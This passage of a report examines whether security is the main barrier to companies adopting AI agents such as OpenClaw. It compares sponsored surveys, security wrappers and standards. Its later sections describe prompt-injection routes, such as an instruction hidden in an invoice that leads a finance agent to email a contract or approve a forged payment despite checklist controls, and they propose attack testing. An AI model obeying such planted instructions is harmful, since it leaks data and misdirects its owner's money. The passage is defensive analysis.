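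Those who see security as the bottleneck can reply that an accountant secretly using an agent isn't the kind of adoption they mean, because the agent has no bank login of its own and the company can't build a process around it. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026) concludes that companies need a security strategy instead of a ban. This is sound, because when employees ignore a ban, the company still faces the risk and has no controls to limit it.

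### Who names security as the main barrier

Surveys disagree about the biggest obstacle to adoption, partly because they cover different groups of people. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* draws on responses from people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. Deloitte surveyed senior managers and executives whose organisations were at least piloting agents. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* is based on a survey of technical leaders, and nearly two-thirds of LangChain's respondents work in technology.

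| Survey | Sample | Leading barriers or challenges | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Security and risk, nearly two-thirds | Advice |
| Docker | More than 800 developers and decision-makers | Security or compliance 40%, cost 35%, technical complexity 33%, skills 32%, unclear return 31% | Container software |
| Deloitte | 501 US leaders, April to June 2026 | Data foundation 72%, trust and governance 70%, cost and complexity of integration 67% | Advice |
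| Anthropic | More than 500 technical leaders, late 2025 | Integration 46%, data quality 42%, managing change 39% | AI models |
| LangChain | 1,340 responses, November to December 2025 | Quality 32%, slow responses 20% | Tools for building and testing agents |
| Pan and colleagues | Builders of 86 deployed agents, 2025 | Reliability and other technical performance 38%, compliance 17%, governance 3% | Nothing (a largely academic study) |

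The surveys asked different questions, so the percentages aren't comparable between rows, but the order within each row is informative. The people overseeing AI in McKinsey's survey put security first, while LangChain's respondents and the builders that Pan and colleagues surveyed put quality or reliability first. Each group may be reporting the problem it deals with every day. But Docker's technical respondents also put security first, so respondents' jobs don't fully explain their answers.

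Company size matters too. In LangChain's survey, 24.9% of respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees cited security, making it the second most common barrier in that group. Only about 18% of all respondents worked at companies that large, so roughly 60 people in the group cited security.

The wording of the survey answers also affects the ranking. McKinsey's category, "security and risk concerns", could include an agent that makes expensive mistakes. When McKinsey asked the same people about particular risks, 74% called inaccuracy highly relevant and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. If the finance assistant might read an invoice for 4,800 euros as 4.80, a risk manager could call that a risk concern and a programmer could call it a quality problem. The answer Deloitte's respondents chose, an inability to "trust and govern" agents, is just as broad.

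McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization*, a survey of 10,018 leaders, ranks the barriers to adopting AI in general. Security couldn't come first because it isn't among the published options. Those include regulatory, ethical and legal concerns, chosen by 41–48% depending on the region, and financial constraints, chosen by 24–27%.

Companies that sell security products pay for much of the evidence that security is the main obstacle to adoption. Apono, which sells access management, reported that security and data concerns had affected 98% of its respondents. According to TechIntelPro's *Apono 2026 Report* (2026), this included any deployment that these concerns had slowed, reduced in scope or subjected to an extra review. The trade magazine 24x7 quotes Apono's chief executive saying that security chiefs "are pressing the brakes", but it also notes that only 21% of respondents reported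 significant delays or cuts.

Okta's *Survey* has a similar problem, because Okta sells sign-in and identity software that addresses the barriers it found. In the survey, 83% of leaders cited data leakage as a barrier and 80% cited agents with too many privileges. Sponsors outside the security industry also influence results. LangChain, which sells tools for testing agents, found that quality was the main problem. CIO Influence's *88% of Enterprises Back AI Agents, Over Half Face Barriers To Deployment* reports that in Britain, the service-management and integration company KTSL found barriers that included skills, business cases and a lack of good data or a technology partner.

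Organisations with no security product to sell also rank security highly, which is the best reply to this objection. McKinsey and Deloitte, for example, sell advice and could profit from almost any answer. Even the academic study by Pan and colleagues contains signs that security holds back adoption. Five of the 20 teams interviewed had to limit what their agent did, or where they used it, to fit older systems and existing security and compliance requirements. Pan and colleagues also report that teams put quality ahead of security partly because they had already reduced the security risk by keeping agents read-only or internal.

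Surveys of builders might also understate how much security matters because they leave out companies that refused to start an agent project over security concerns. Those companies have no agent to include among the 86 deployed systems, and Deloitte excluded companies that had not begun a pilot. Security may therefore matter more in the decision to start than it appears to in these results.

Cost and unclear returns are also plausible barriers to adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that one in five organisations had limited their AI use because of operating costs, but only about one in ten had limited agents for that reason. More have yet to show a financial benefit, as only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier.

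Besides installing software, organisations have to prepare their business processes and workforce for agents, and a safer sandbox wouldn't shorten that work. In Deloitte's survey, 16% of leaders called their business processes prepared for agents and 5% called them highly prepared. Half said their organisation was investing too little in preparing its workforce. One healthcare architect told Deloitte that redesigning a process was too expensive because a project had to show a return within three to six months.

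The surveys show that security is one of the largest barriers to adoption, especially for big organisations, but they don't establish that it is the main barrier for agents in general. The evidence that it is the main barrier is stronger for OpenClaw and for tasks such as payments. Deloitte found that companies have so far scaled agents mostly in lower-risk, repeatable work, as one would expect if they fear the consequences of a mistake or an attack.

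### Whether wrappers have changed anything

If security were the main obstacle to adoption, companies should have started using more agents once security wrappers became available. The timing of the available evidence makes this hard to test.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. NemoClaw can explain very little of this increase. The 2026 survey ran from 4 May to 8 June, seven to twelve weeks after NVIDIA released NemoClaw, when NVIDIA was still telling users not to run it in production. The survey also covered every kind of agent.

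Among smaller organisations, the share stayed flat at 22%. NemoClaw is free, so the lack of an affordable wrapper doesn't seem to have been the only thing holding them back. They may not have had the staff to configure one or the time to try it.

Companies that manage risk more actively tend to use more agents. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 respondents whose organisations got significant value and at least 5% of their operating profit from AI. In most business functions, these organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. This fits the argument that security is a bottleneck, but companies with more agents also have more reason to control them, and a large budget could pay for both.

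By late September, six months after NemoClaw's release, Lin still described the deployment of persistent agents as limited. Forrester's *Agentic AI Enters Its Enterprise Execution Era* calls OpenClaw close to being relevant to enterprises but "not a turnkey solution". OpenClaw Enterprise came out too late for any of these surveys to cover it. No one seems to have published a count of companies that lifted a ban or gave an agent new access because of NemoClaw or OpenClaw Enterprise.

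A company could get better evidence by listing the agent projects its security department rejected, offering those teams a wrapper, and counting how many projects start and are still running six months later. If most fail for lack of good data or a clear benefit, security was not the only obstacle.

### When safety costs too much usefulness

A wrapper can also defeat its own purpose. Suppose a company adopts an agent only if

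V − C − L > 0,

where V is the value of the work it saves each month, C is the cost of running it and L is the expected loss from attacks and mistakes. A wrapper reduces L, but it also adds to C, and it reduces V whenever it blocks something useful. With invented figures in euros, the finance assistant might look like this:

| Set-up | V | C | L | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 2,000 | 900 | 1,500 | −400 |
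| Moderate wrapper | 1,700 | 1,000 | 400 | +300 |
| Very tight wrapper | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | −200 |

The moderate wrapper makes the assistant worth adopting, while the very tight one makes it safer but useless. If the assistant saved only 800 euros of work without a wrapper, it would cost more to run than it saved, and no wrapper could fix that. The company's main barrier would then be an unclear return, even if its risk managers worried about security.

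In EMA's *The State of AI Friction*, a survey of 152 IT and security leaders, more than 80% said that security concerns had led them, at least occasionally, to deploy agents in a "diminished state". Nearly 83% said security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, mostly by a month or longer. Security leaders tend to report security problems, but these answers are more useful than a ranking of worries because they describe what companies did.

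Controlled tests show the same tension, with SeClaw resisting most attacks but finishing fewer than half of its tasks. But Pan and colleagues studied agents that companies already use, and found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control and their agents still saved time. For a narrow job, tight restrictions may remove only abilities that the agent never needed. An assistant that checks invoices loses little if it can't install software or write to strangers.

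The tradeoff between security and usefulness is harder for a general assistant, whose owner wants it to handle whatever comes up. OpenClaw became popular as that kind of agent. Better security wrappers would probably increase adoption first for narrow jobs with clear limits, and more slowly for agents that can do anything their owners can.

### The call for a common standard

A bank that wants to use an agent has to assess each product's sandbox, credentials, approvals and logs separately. In Docker's survey, 52% of respondents in financial services struggled to identify which tools they could trust. A common standard could spare each bank from repeating that work and would give auditors and suppliers the same definitions.

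But people mean different things by such a standard. Okta found that 95% of organisations would feel more confident deploying AI if there were a standardised protocol. Its example was Cross App Access, a protocol Okta developed to govern how an agent gets access to a company's applications. The standard Lin wants is broader and includes safety and governance. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the model company Mistral, said on Huang's panel that the building blocks for governance are harder to provide than a computer with OpenClaw installed.

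An access protocol would help give the finance assistant narrow, revocable permission to read one folder, but it wouldn't show whether a hidden line in an invoice can make the assistant misuse that permission.

Public guidance addresses that problem more directly, though it mostly sets out principles. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list of the ten main risks for agents. It starts with attackers redirecting an agent's goal, followed by the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. OWASP advises companies to give an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. Under that advice, the finance assistant could prepare payments but not release them.

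Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in the same month that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to design systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. In the United States, the standards agency NIST asked for public comment on securing agents in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards in February. Under NIST's older, voluntary framework for AI risk, organisations are meant to assign responsibility for a system, identify and measure its risks, and act on the results.

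China's national vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw in March, and the country's central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* in Tom's Hardware.

### Meeting a checklist and resisting an attack

A company can follow a checklist drawn from such guidance and still lose the contract or the 4,800 euros. Most of the items are about whether a control exists, but an attacker only needs a route that the control doesn't cover.

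| Checklist item | How an attack can still succeed | A more informative test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in a sandbox | It emails the contract through the permitted mail server | Plant an instruction in an invoice and watch the outgoing mail |
| The gateway requires a login | The instruction arrives inside an ordinary document | Send the document from an outside address |
| A person approves payments | The approver sees the right name and amount but not the forged account | Mix forged invoices with real ones and count the approvals |
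| The company keeps audit logs | The log records the theft after it has happened | Ask an investigator to reconstruct a staged theft from the logs |

McKinsey rates organisations on four levels of maturity in responsible AI, but the rating doesn't measure how many attacks an organisation could withstand. The average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at about 8% and confidence in how organisations respond to incidents fell. The steady share might still be a good result if companies were using more AI.

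Checklists are still worth having. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and one checklist item would be enough to catch this quickly. Checklists also make responsibilities clear, which matters because McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without. But a checklist doesn't adapt when attackers change their methods, and a vendor can design a product to pass it.

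A standard for agents with access to payments should require a list of settings and a set of test attacks. Testers would report how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary invoices the agent still processed correctly. They would also have to repeat the tests after each major change to the model, the agent or the wrapper, because the results apply only to the combination tested.
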